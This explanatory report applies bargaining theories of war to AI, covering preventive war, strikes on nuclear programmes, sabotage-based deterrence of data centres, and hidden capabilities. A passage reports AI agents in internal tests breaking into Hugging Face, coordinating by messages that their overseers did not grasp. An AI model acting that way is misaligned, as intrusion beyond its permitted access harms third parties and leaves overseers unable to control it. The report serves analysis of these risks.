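# International cooperation on conflict under advanced technology: what could weaken it and which institutions could sustain it

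## How states settle conflicts without war, and why they sometimes fail

International cooperation on conflict is how governments settle disputes, or keep them from growing, without going to war. Diplomats negotiate treaties and borders. Mediators carry proposals between governments that will not meet, peacekeepers patrol ceasefire lines, and rival military commands keep hotlines open. Standing bodies such as the United Nations Security Council and the International Atomic Energy Agency let states raise complaints, arrange inspections and vote. Most disputes between states never lead to fighting, but some do. Researchers and governments now ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies will make war more common, either by giving governments less reason to settle or by making settlements harder to reach.

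Political scientists most often explain war as the result of failed bargaining.

### The bargaining model

War is a puzzle because it kills people and destroys wealth, yet still ends with some division of whatever the two sides fought over. If they had agreed on the same division beforehand, both would have kept what the fighting destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that the usual explanations miss this point. No world government stops states from using force, and a government may expect to gain more from a war than it loses, but neither fact explains why two governments could not find a settlement that left both better off.

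His model has two states, A and B, which dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting also causes losses worth a to A and b to B, in the same units as the prize. On average, then, war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A prefers a settlement to war if its share x is larger than p − a. B receives the rest, 1 − x, and prefers the settlement to war if 1 − x is larger than 1 − p − b, which means that x is smaller than p + b. Any share for A between p − a and p + b is therefore better than war for both states. This set of settlements is the bargaining range, and its width is a + b, the two states' combined losses from war.

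Suppose that A would win a war with probability 0.6 and that each side would lose 0.1 of the value in dispute by fighting. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Because fighting would destroy the remaining 0.2, any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both sides better off than war. If A holds only 0.3 today, it has reason to threaten an attack. B does better to hand over another 0.2 and keep 0.5 than to fight for an expected 0.3.

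The costs a and b are measured relative to how much each state values the prize, so a state that cares little about it has high costs even if few of its soldiers would die. A change in p shifts the range without narrowing it. If a new weapon makes A stronger, A can demand a larger share in peace, but this does not by itself make war more likely, provided both governments see the change and can adjust to it.

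Fearon's argument that a range exists rests on three assumptions, which he considers mild. First, both governments know there is some true probability of victory, even if their estimates differ. Second, neither likes to gamble for its own sake (he names Hitler as a possible exception), so each would take a guaranteed half of the prize over a coin toss for all of it. Third, the prize can be divided.

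### Why bargaining fails

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. In the same example, if B's generals believe that a weapon A has never seen raises B's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.7, B will want at least 0.6. A still wants at least 0.5, so no division of 1 can satisfy both. B could tell A about the weapon, so ignorance alone does not explain why they might fight. Fearon argues that each side also has a motive to misrepresent what it knows. A government gains from claiming that it would fight whether or not it is bluffing, so the claim carries no information. For example, on 18 July 1914 Germany's secretary of state told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia.

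States sometimes have a motive to hide their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan. A costly signal can persuade a rival. This is an act that shows a state's intent because a state with other intentions would be unwilling to take it. Calling up troops is one example, but it can also make war more likely. Without such a signal, a government has to guess how much its rival will concede. A larger demand wins more if the rival yields but raises the chance of war.

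A commitment problem can prevent a settlement that both sides want, even when neither has secrets, because one of them will later have reason to break it. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. Between states, the problem can lead to preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later and cannot rely on its rival's future restraint. It can also lead to a pre-emptive attack, in which a state strikes because it thinks the other side is about to. The problem also arises when the disputed thing is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use the gain to press for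 more, and the Winter War followed. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced all of these cases to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power that leaves the side about to grow stronger unable to credibly promise enough to avert war.

Indivisible stakes are the third possible explanation for war. If the prize is a throne or a holy site that one side must hold entirely, the shares between 0.5 and 0.7 may not be available. Fearon accepted the logic but doubted that it accounts for many wars. Disputes usually have several parts, and governments can pay one another, trade one issue against another, take turns or draw lots. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. When governments fail to find such an arrangement, the obstacle is usually domestic politics and convention. Before the Franco-Prussian War, presumably nobody considered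 having the rival candidates alternate on the Spanish throne.

Powell went further and denied that indivisibility is a separate cause of war. If a lottery awards the whole prize to A with probability 0.6, which is also A's chance of winning a war, the expected share is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Each side then does better than in war by the 0.1 it would have lost by fighting, without dividing the prize. The obstacle is a commitment problem, because the loser of the lottery could refuse to hand the prize over.

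### Objections to the model

The historian Geoffrey Blainey agreed that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, but he blamed the disagreement on national pride and wishful thinking. Fearon conceded much of this. His theory implies that a rival's refusal to back down should make leaders less confident of winning, but he knew of no clear case in the diplomatic record of a leader reasoning this way. This weakens the claim that secrets about military strength cause many wars. The bargaining range still exists, because both sides would gain from avoiding war whether or not their leaders see it, but better information helps only when leaders take it in.

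Another objection is that the model treats each state as a single actor, although the people who order wars rarely bear the costs. Fearon set aside leaders who profit from war, though he called such causes very important in practice. The model can include these leaders if a and b stand for the costs to those who decide. Suppose that A's ruler expects a war to secure his hold on office, a private gain that exceeds his costs by 0.15. He will then accept nothing below 0.75, and B will offer nothing above 0.7, so no settlement is acceptable to both. If his net gain were only 0.05, he would accept as little as 0.65, leaving a narrow range of possible settlements. A self-interested leader therefore makes war more likely but not certain, and how likely depends partly on what the other side would lose.

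Powell's solution, a lottery, assumes that people are willing to trade what is in dispute, so it is harder to apply to values they refuse to trade. Someone who regards selling holy ground as a betrayal will not accept a lottery for it either. Powell cites Hassner, who found that the parties to disputes over sacred places often see those places as inherently indivisible, and Goddard, who argues that a territory comes to look indivisible because of how each side justifies its claim during bargaining. If Goddard is right, negotiators may be able to avoid creating some of these deadlocks.

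Powell himself criticizes the emphasis on information. In models where secrets are the only obstacle to a settlement, a threatened state that knows the facts always prefers to buy its rival off. Britain instead made concessions while Hitler's aims were unclear and fought in 1939 once they had become clearer. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating him. Long civil wars are also hard to explain by secrets alone. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and after a few years of fighting both sides usually know each other's strength well. Such cases suggest that commitment problems explain more than secrets do, at least for the longest wars.

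Any such model is also limited in what it can predict. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war started is like explaining why a coin landed heads. Fearon had already granted that secrecy and the lack of a world government are always present, and so cannot explain why one crisis ends in war and another does not. The explanation has to come from things that vary, such as the size of a shift in power or the cost of fighting, and a new technology might change these.

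### What institutions can do

Two firms in a contract dispute will often prefer binding arbitration to a trial, because their odds of winning are about the same and the costs are lower. Powell uses this comparison to show that states lack a binding way to settle disputes. Arbitration works because the loser has to accept the ruling, but a powerful state can often ignore one. International institutions therefore seldom enforce settlements outright, and instead make them easier to reach or give states more to lose by breaking them.

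Some ways of settling conflicts reveal information. An inspector can count a government's missiles and report a number that nobody would have believed from the government itself. A mediator can learn in confidence what each side would accept, and a hotline lets one government explain an accident before the other takes it for an attack. But a state whose strength depends on secrecy, as Japan's did in 1904, loses some of that strength by letting inspectors in.

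Others give states more to lose by breaking a promise. A public treaty puts a leader's reputation at stake, peacekeepers on a ceasefire line make a surprise attack harder to deny, and outside powers can tie aid or trade to good conduct. If attacking would also lose A 0.1 in trade, A's total losses from an attack in the example rise to 0.2, and the bargaining range widens from 0.5–0.7 to 0.4–0.7, but only if A believes that the penalty would follow.

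The basic model leaves out governments' need for time, because its two governments know everything and decide immediately. Real governments have to check reports, correct errors and consult allies. A truce, or a rule that states must announce large military exercises in advance, gives them hours or weeks to do this, and a government that can safely wait is under less pressure to act on a guess.

Finally, institutions help to divide gains. In the example, A and B can still quarrel over where to settle within the range, which is 0.2 wide. A border commission or a formula for shared revenue gives them a particular point to settle on. Transfers can also ease a shift in power. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" as a transfer of this kind. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain something too, which reduced their reason to attack it before it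 grew stronger.

### Which technologies

Advanced technology here means primarily AI, but also drones, cyber operations and nuclear weapons. AI includes both the software that armed forces use to find targets or advise commanders and frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which could affect economic and military strength much more broadly. *Global trends in armed conflict*, a survey of 2025 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes AI-assisted targeting, autonomous weapons, drone swarms and cyber operations as routine in armed conflict. This report includes nuclear weapons, though they are much older, because governments built many of their hotlines, inspections and arms limits around them.

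In the model, a technology could make p change faster, hide its true value, shorten the time for bargaining or lower the costs a and b. It could also have the opposite effect, for instance if better sensors made hidden forces easier to count.

### Armed conflict in 2025

The most widely used figures on armed conflict come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden, whose records begin in 1946. In Uppsala University's *UCDP* release of June 2026 its researchers counted 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, meaning conflicts with a government on at least one side. That is the highest number on record. Thirteen of them were wars, with at least 1,000 battle deaths in the year. Eight were conflicts between states, also a record, against two in 2023. Bartlett (2026), in *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII*, lists the eight:

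- Russia and Ukraine
- Iran and Israel
- India and Pakistan
- Thailand and Cambodia
- Afghanistan and Pakistan
- Israel's conflict in Syria
- Israel's conflict in Yemen
- the United States and Britain against Yemen's Houthis

The count includes conflicts with as few as 25 deaths in a year, so it covers both border clashes and the war in Ukraine, which killed at least 94,700 people in 2025.

The total of about 244,600 deaths covers all organised violence, much of it outside wars between states. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad 2026), a Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) report based on the Uppsala data, says that about 153,000 people died in battle in state-based conflicts, which include civil wars. Another 76,500 died in deliberate attacks on civilians, mostly in Sudan, and some 14,500 in fighting between groups such as drug cartels.

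The totals are uncertain. Uppsala's figures imply a steep rise in deaths from 187,000 in 2024, whereas SIPRI's count fell by 4.2 per cent to 238,000. SIPRI also counted six interstate conflicts, while Uppsala counted eight. Uppsala revises its numbers as evidence comes in. *Organized violence 1989–2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims* (Davies, Pettersson and colleagues, 2025) put deaths in 2024 at almost 160,000, which Uppsala has since raised to 187,000. Both institutes agree that the number of interstate conflicts doubled from 2024 to 2025.

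That increase may be connected with the spread of new weapons. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026 Briefing* (2026), drone attacks rose by roughly 11,500 per cent between 2018 and 2025, and the number of state-based conflicts doubled in 15 years. *Global Peacefulness Deteriorates*, an article from the security professionals' association ASIS, quotes an analyst at the institute who names the growing use of technology in warfare as one reason for the decline in peace.

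The figures cannot establish this. The same Institute for Economics & Peace briefing attributes nearly all the growth in conflicts to civil wars with foreign involvement, and dates the start of that growth to 2010, well before the period in which it measured the surge in drone attacks. Wars also create demand for drones, so conflict may be driving the use of the technology rather than the reverse. To tell which is happening, researchers would have to compare disputes in which the parties had the technology with similar disputes in which they did not, which they cannot do with annual totals.

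Other explanations fit the same numbers. PRIO points to geopolitical rivalry, border disputes and escalation in the Middle East, and the Uppsala researchers discuss the United States' turn away from the international order it built. In an NPR interview republished by Arizona Public Radio (2026), Therése Pettersson, one of the Uppsala researchers, said that they cannot really identify the cause from the data. She also told Bartlett that the rise in conflicts between states began before the current US administration and that no single decision or leader can explain it.

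## Fast shifts in power and promises that cannot bind

A state that expects to grow weaker may prefer war now to years of worsening settlements, because its rival's promises will not bind once the rival is stronger. Fearon stressed that such a state fears the peace it will have to accept later, and need not expect an invasion. In his example, the Gulf War of 1991, an Iraq that had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia would have had considerable leverage over the United States, which relied on oil, even though it would not have invaded.

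### When a declining state attacks

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, such as a year's revenue from a disputed region. The declining side would win a war with probability p1 today, and with a lower probability p2 from the next period onwards. The winner keeps the prize permanently. War costs each side a share d of the prize in the current period and every later one. Both sides value a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff today, where δ lies between 0 and 1. An income of 1 in every period, starting now, is therefore worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

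If the declining side attacks now, it expects p1 − d per period, worth (p1 − d)/(1 − δ) in total. If it waits, the most it can get today is the whole prize, worth 1. From the next period on the rising side makes the offers, and it will offer only enough to prevent a war, which is p2 − d. The declining side therefore attacks if

(p1 − d)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ(p2 − d)/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

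p1 − δ·p2 > (1 − δ)(1 + d).

If p1 = 0.6, δ = 0.9 and d = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.11, so war follows once p2 falls below about 0.54. If p2 is 0.5, war now is worth 5 to the declining side and waiting is worth at most 4.6. Both sides would do better than war if the rising side kept a promise to give its rival 0.55 of the prize for ever. The declining side would then get 5.5 instead of 5, and the rising side 4.5 instead of 3. But once the rising side is stronger, it will need to hand over only 0.4 to keep the peace, and both governments know this in advance.

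The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If the fall from 0.6 to 0.5 takes two periods, passing through 0.55, the left-hand side is 0.105 at the first step and 0.1 at the second. Both are below 0.11, so there is no war. At each step the rising side can compensate the declining side with an immediate concession, so the declining side does not have to rely on a promise. A less patient declining side would also accept a larger fall. At δ = 0.5 it would accept any fall that left it at least a 0.1 chance of winning, because it cares less about the later periods in which it would be weak.

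The result is this sensitive to a drop of six percentage points in large part because of the assumption that the rising side will later keep everything the two sides save by not fighting. In Powell's own example, the declining side makes the offers. That side would then keep p2 + d per period and, with the numbers above, would attack only if p2 fell below about 0.34. His general rule is that bargaining must break down when the shift in power in one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by avoiding war. If p2 is between 0.34 and 0.54, peace depends on whether the stronger side will later leave the weaker one a decent share, so restraint and outside guarantees could help.

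Powell also describes a declining or threatened state that could stay safe only at great expense. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the United States could deter the Soviet Union by keeping its lead. Although he did not start a war, he warned that the cost, if it continued indefinitely, "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

Historians disagree about how often such motives lead to war. A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon concludes more cautiously that in 1914 fear of decline made Berlin more willing to risk war but was not the only cause. German leaders feared that as Russian military power grew, Russia would pursue a bolder policy in the Balkans that could destabilise Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there, but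 the promise was hardly worth proposing because Austria could not have enforced it against a stronger Russia. Still, German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

### When nobody is sure that the shift is coming

The condition assumes that both governments know p2. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* introduced a wider audience to the work of Alex Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who relaxed that assumption. They observed that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a deliberate decision to arm. If the other side can see that decision, and the shift would be large relative to the cost of war, the threat of a preventive attack deters the state from arming. If a state can arm in secret, it may try to finish before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack on suspicion, sometimes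 hitting a state that was not arming. Debs and Monteiro applied this argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

Extending the example shows that the larger the feared loss, the less likely it has to be for an attack to be worthwhile. Suppose the declining side thinks the shift will come with probability q, and that otherwise its chance of winning will stay at 0.6. If the shift would lower that chance to 0.5, attacking is worthwhile only when q is above roughly 0.56. If the shift would lower it to 0.1, a q of about 0.11 is enough. A government that fears near-total defeat therefore has reason to attack even when it thinks the chance of the shift is only about one in nine, and most of these attacks would fall on rivals who posed no such threat.

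### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons are the closest historical case, because a state that acquires them becomes much harder to coerce almost immediately. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or considered doing so. They found such plans more likely where the two states had already fought each other, where the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and where the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. This fits the bargaining account fairly well, since a friendly government's bomb changes little when the two states have little to bargain over.

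The size of a shift in power is by itself a poor predictor of preventive attack, as two cases that ended in restraint show. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025). The United States carried out neither attack, although the shift in each case was far larger than six percentage points.

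Part of the reason may be that war in the model settles the dispute for good, whereas a bombed programme usually recovers. In the example, the declining side loses 0.1 in every later period after a fall to 0.5, or 1 in total. A strike that postpones the fall by five periods avoids only about 0.41 of that loss, before subtracting losses from the strike and any retaliation. Governments have mostly attacked where they expected those further losses to be low. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. The Stuxnet computer worm, generally attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked a significant share of Iran's uranium centrifuges in the late 2000s and delayed the programme without ending it.

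In June 2025 Israel, and then the United States, bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Three months earlier the American director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, so the attackers acted on what Iran might soon be able to do, much as Debs and Monteiro would expect. The case also shows a commitment problem on the stronger side. Iran had accepted limits on its programme in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions, and the United States left the agreement three years later. An Iranian government deciding whether to accept new limits had to consider whether the United States would keep a new agreement. The attack is an imperfect test of the theory, though, because Israel and Iran had already exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024, and Israel had other reasons to want Iran weaker.

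### The claim that a lead in AI could be decisive

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect AI to shift power more than the bomb did, and faster. They are concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In their scenario, an AI system can do world-class AI research at perhaps 100 times human speed. Its owner runs 10,000 copies to design the next generation of systems, which then designs its own successor, and the process repeats. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A rival that started slightly behind could then fall many years behind before it had time to respond.

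The state ahead in research would next use that lead to develop weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two possible results. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overwhelm its rivals in most respects, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroys their critical infrastructure, but their nuclear deterrents would remain intact. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also neutralise those deterrents, by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building an effective missile defence. A lasting strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position.

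In terms of the condition, p2 would fall close to zero in a single step. No prior concession could make up for such a loss, and a promise of good behaviour afterwards would depend on goodwill alone, since nobody could punish a breach. Hendrycks and colleagues add that rivals would be in danger even if the leading state had no hostile plans, because it might lose control of its AI system. However, their case depends on three steps, none of which guarantees the next. AI would have to speed up its own development by a large factor, the leading state would have to advance faster than rivals could catch up through imitation and espionage, and it would have to build and deploy working weapons before they could adapt.

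### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to act before a rival reaches that point, so they propose a stable balance based on the threat of sabotage. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state would start by spying to learn what a rival was building. It could then have insiders tamper with training data, or hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished system performs worse than expected. If this failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and as a last resort threaten targets unrelated to AI.

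The proposal assumes that no state can protect a large AI project. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Building them deep underground would, by the paper's estimate, take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Underground data centres would still be exposed to insiders and hackers, and a rival could strike during construction. The paper argues that if every government understands this, none will begin a bid for monopoly, and no long treaty negotiation will be needed. It still recommends some arrangements to keep the balance steady, including clearly communicated steps of escalation, data centres far from cities and an understanding that neither side will fortify them. This last arrangement is modelled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers agreed to stay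 vulnerable to each other's missiles.

Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after a visible attack, whereas under MAIM it would strike in peacetime, based on a forecast of what a rival's computers will soon produce. The same data centres also train commercial products, and the calculation with q suggests that a government which believes everything is at stake will act on thin evidence. The balance depends on both sides setting roughly the same threshold for escalation, but Hendrycks and colleagues list defining such thresholds among the "wicked problems" of AI policy, by which they mean problems without a final solution.

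*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence is more promising than a race but has serious faults. Deterrence could delay the most advanced systems for a while, but the paper considers a permanent halt to AI progress implausible. Deterrent threats could also escalate into military conflict. If developers learned to protect their projects well against hacking and sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. Security measures taken for other reasons, such as keeping terrorists from stealing AI systems, might therefore weaken the mutual restraint between great powers.

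Past attacks on nuclear programmes offer little reassurance about attacks on data centres, because the attackers were stronger than their targets and faced no nuclear retaliation. If the United States or China attacked the other's data centres, the other could respond with nuclear weapons, or with a lesser step that escalated to their use. Covert sabotage carries less of that risk, but it also deters less, because a government that mistakes the damage for a software fault has no reason to fear another attack.

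### Whether nuclear retaliation would survive

Fearon answered the claim about decisive advantage in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people can, but Fearon also uses the term to cover superintelligence. He argues that AGI will not let any state escape the threat of losing its own cities, because a disarming first strike would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once. Nobody can rehearse such an operation, and the attacker would have to act on incomplete information about a system with a vast number of parts.

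The defender can adapt even if it has no comparable AI. It can build decoys and disconnect its command computers from outside networks. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between plans, a machine can't predict the choice, at least until the order goes out. If missile defence became perfect, the threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory, as traffickers do with drugs. Fearon also points out that factories still have to produce a brilliantly designed weapon, and armed forces have to make thousands of decisions about how to use it, often with officials and officers who disagree.

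Fearon's historical evidence is North Korea. It has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy by comparison, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. American superiority in warheads and everything else has not noticeably helped Washington stop the country's weapons programme. Fearon infers that even a huge economic lead built on AI would not let one nuclear power safely invade another. He is more worried that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

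Fearon complains, with some reason, that people can win every argument if they may credit AI with any capability they like. But he does not rebut some of the capabilities they suggest. He is not sure what anyone could do if AI could identify and blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons, and he answers the suggestion that it might detect every smuggled device only by saying that this would really be something. The evidence from North Korea concerns survival, but Fearon's earlier article explained why a state can have reason to fight without fearing for its survival. A state facing subnuclear dominance might keep its territory but lose most disputes over trade, shipping lanes or the fate of an ally. China and the United States have far more to lose in such disputes than an isolated dictatorship like North Korea does.

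Nuclear weapons also reduce the temptation to start a preventive war. In the model, if retaliation would cost each side more than it could win, so that d is larger than p1, the declining side never gains by attacking, however small p2 becomes. A leader who fears that the deterrent will stop working next year would still have to attack this year, while the rival's arsenal is intact. Open war between nuclear powers is therefore a poor response to an AI race. Covert sabotage is more likely, but it could escalate.

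The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) notes that mutual deterrence rests on weapons that can survive a first strike, and that military planners have long considered attacks meant to cripple an enemy's nuclear forces. On this view, AI could undermine deterrence if it found enough submarines and launchers for missile defences to deal with the rest. Whether it could do so depends on how much AI also helps the side hiding its weapons. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a notice of a RAND report, quotes the report's advice that American forces use AI in ways that exploit deception and large numbers of weapons. If that preliminary assessment is right, a defender's decoys could improve along with an attacker's sensors.

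Leaders' beliefs about what AI can do may matter before anyone knows whether they are true. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on these beliefs, and Jim Mitre and the book's other editors conclude that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. RAND's crisis exercises provide some evidence for this. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive American response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. An exercise carries none of the risks of a real decision, and the participants may also have differed in other ways, but the result is what the bargaining model predicts.

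Two other contributors to the collection disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks it might be, if it were also more transparent, because the dangerous time is the long period when nobody knows how close a rival has come. Miles Brundage thinks speed leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety. The condition for preventive war also favours a slower race, but for a different reason. A loss of power that would lead to war if it happened all at once can happen peacefully if it is spread over two steps.

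Evidence that does not yet exist, at least in public, could settle much of the disagreement. The most important question is whether any state can track all of a rival's submarines and mobile launchers at once, with enough confidence to risk retaliation against its own cities. Navies can test part of this against their own submarines, but they would be very unlikely to publish the findings. Another question is how long a lead in research takes to become a lead in deployed weapons. If rivals are only months behind and deployment takes years, power will shift in steps small enough to bargain over. MAIM would work only if sabotage delayed a project for longer than the victim needed to rebuild it in a safer place.

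Governments will have to choose policies before they have these answers, and the proposed policies conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI industry more resilient, so that rivals have less to gain by attacking it. If a lead in AI would be decisive, vulnerable data centres may deter each side from seeking it. Otherwise, leaving them exposed protects nobody and gives a frightened rival an easy target.

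## Hidden capabilities, more actors and attacks of unknown origin

A government that cannot see how strong its rival is today has to guess, and a sensible guess can still lead to war. Private information that one side cannot or will not share is enough to create this risk, even if neither side fears decline or reasons badly.

### The gamble

Suppose A makes a single offer to B of a share of a prize worth 1, and B may have a hidden capability, such as a way to disable A's air defences. B would win a war with probability 0.6 if it has the capability and 0.3 if it does not. Each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, so B will reject any offer below 0.5 if it has the capability and below 0.2 if it does not. B knows whether it has the capability, but A has only an estimate, h, of the probability that it does.

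A can play safe by offering 0.5, which B accepts in either case, leaving A with 0.5. Or it can offer 0.2. Without the capability, B accepts and A keeps 0.8. With it, B fights, and A can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. On average the low offer is worth

0.8(1 − h) + 0.3h = 0.8 − 0.5h

to A, which is more than 0.5 whenever h is below 0.6. A therefore makes the low offer even when it thinks the capability slightly more likely to exist than not. War follows if B does have the capability, so if A's estimate is sound, the chance of war is h, and it can be almost 60 per cent.

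The low offer saves A 0.3 if B is weak. If B is strong, the low offer leaves A 0.2 worse off than the safe offer would, which is the combined cost of the war. More generally, if the capability adds D to B's chance of winning, and war costs the two sides a and b, A makes the low offer when h is below D/(D + a + b). A hidden capability that raised B's chance from 0.3 to 0.9 would move this threshold from 0.6 to 0.75, because A would have to concede much more to satisfy a strong B. With the original capability but a war that cost each side 0.3, A would make the low offer only when h was below 1/3.

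B cannot solve this by talking, because a weak B would gain 0.3 from a successful bluff. A strong B could offer proof, but it gains nothing by doing so. It gets 0.5 if A knows about the capability and concedes a larger share, and it expects the same 0.5 if A gambles and they fight. Proof can also weaken B. A missile still works after being shown on parade, but a cyber weapon often depends on a flaw that its target has not found, and A can repair the flaw once it has seen the weapon. B's chance of winning then falls back to 0.3 and its share to 0.2.

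Real governments can make a second offer after a refusal. This helps less than it seems to, because a weak B that expects a better offer will also refuse the first one. A refusal is evidence that B is strong only if waiting hurts a weak state more than a strong one.

### Counting AI capability

A satellite can photograph a data centre as easily as a missile silo, and the building's size and power supply give a rough idea of how much computing power it has to train or run AI systems. The photograph does not show which algorithms run inside or what the resulting models can do. Developers also keep some models for internal use.

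A model's size is a poor guide to its capability, as an incident in July 2026 showed. During tests at the American developer OpenAI, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. In a technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributed much of the activity to a research model that it used internally and did not intend to release. OpenAI said this model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it was already selling. Yet the company's first statement, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), called it "even more capable". A rival that judged OpenAI by its chips or its products would have underestimated the company's capabilities.

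The example of the gamble assumes that B at least knows its own strength, but OpenAI did not fully know what its agents were doing. Two weeks before the intrusion, its staff traced an alert to a test, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The leaders of its incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. A government that relies on such a laboratory could misstate its own strength without meaning to.

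*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two causes of war to this situation. The essay claims that both contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, but gives more weight to commitment problems, as Powell does for war in general.

Rivals may also become easier to assess. A foreign intelligence service, like anyone else, can download an open-weight model and test it. A spy who copied a closed model could test that too, whereas a stolen drawing alone would not let a spy test a missile. AI can also speed up the analysis of what spies and sensors collect. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack in hours, when this would usually take days. Kempkey, Boddy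 and Ge-Wang (2026) mostly discuss dangers in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, but they accept that AI-assisted monitoring may make events in a conflict easier to observe.

Better intelligence usually helps A, but it can make war more likely if A would otherwise have been careful. Suppose A's spies report correctly four times out of five, whether or not B has the capability. If A starts with h = 0.5 and has no spies, it gambles, and the chance of war is 50 per cent. With spies, A gambles only when they report that the capability is absent, and war follows only if they are wrong, which cuts the chance to 10 per cent. If A starts with h = 0.7 and has no spies, it makes the safe offer and there is no chance of war. With spies, a report that the capability is absent lowers A's estimate to about 0.37, so A gambles, and the overall chance of war rises to 14 per cent.

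### Knowing who attacked

A threat of retaliation deters an attack only if the victim can identify the attacker. Enforcing a treaty also requires identifying the violator, with evidence that the other members will accept. In the first section's example, a trade penalty of 0.1 lowered the bottom of the bargaining range from 0.5 to 0.4. If B could trace the attack to A only half the time, the expected penalty would be 0.05 and the range would begin at 0.45. Mistaken accusations weaken the threat further. If B would punish A 60 per cent of the time when A was guilty and 20 per cent of the time when A was innocent, holding back would reduce A's risk of punishment by only 40 percentage points.

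When only a few states can build a tool, its sophistication suggests that one of them made it. This clue becomes less useful as more governments, companies and criminals acquire comparable AI. OpenAI also warned after its own incident that, with AI agents, sophisticated cyber operations no longer need continuous human direction. Investigators may therefore trace an attack to the right computers and still not know whether anyone ordered it.

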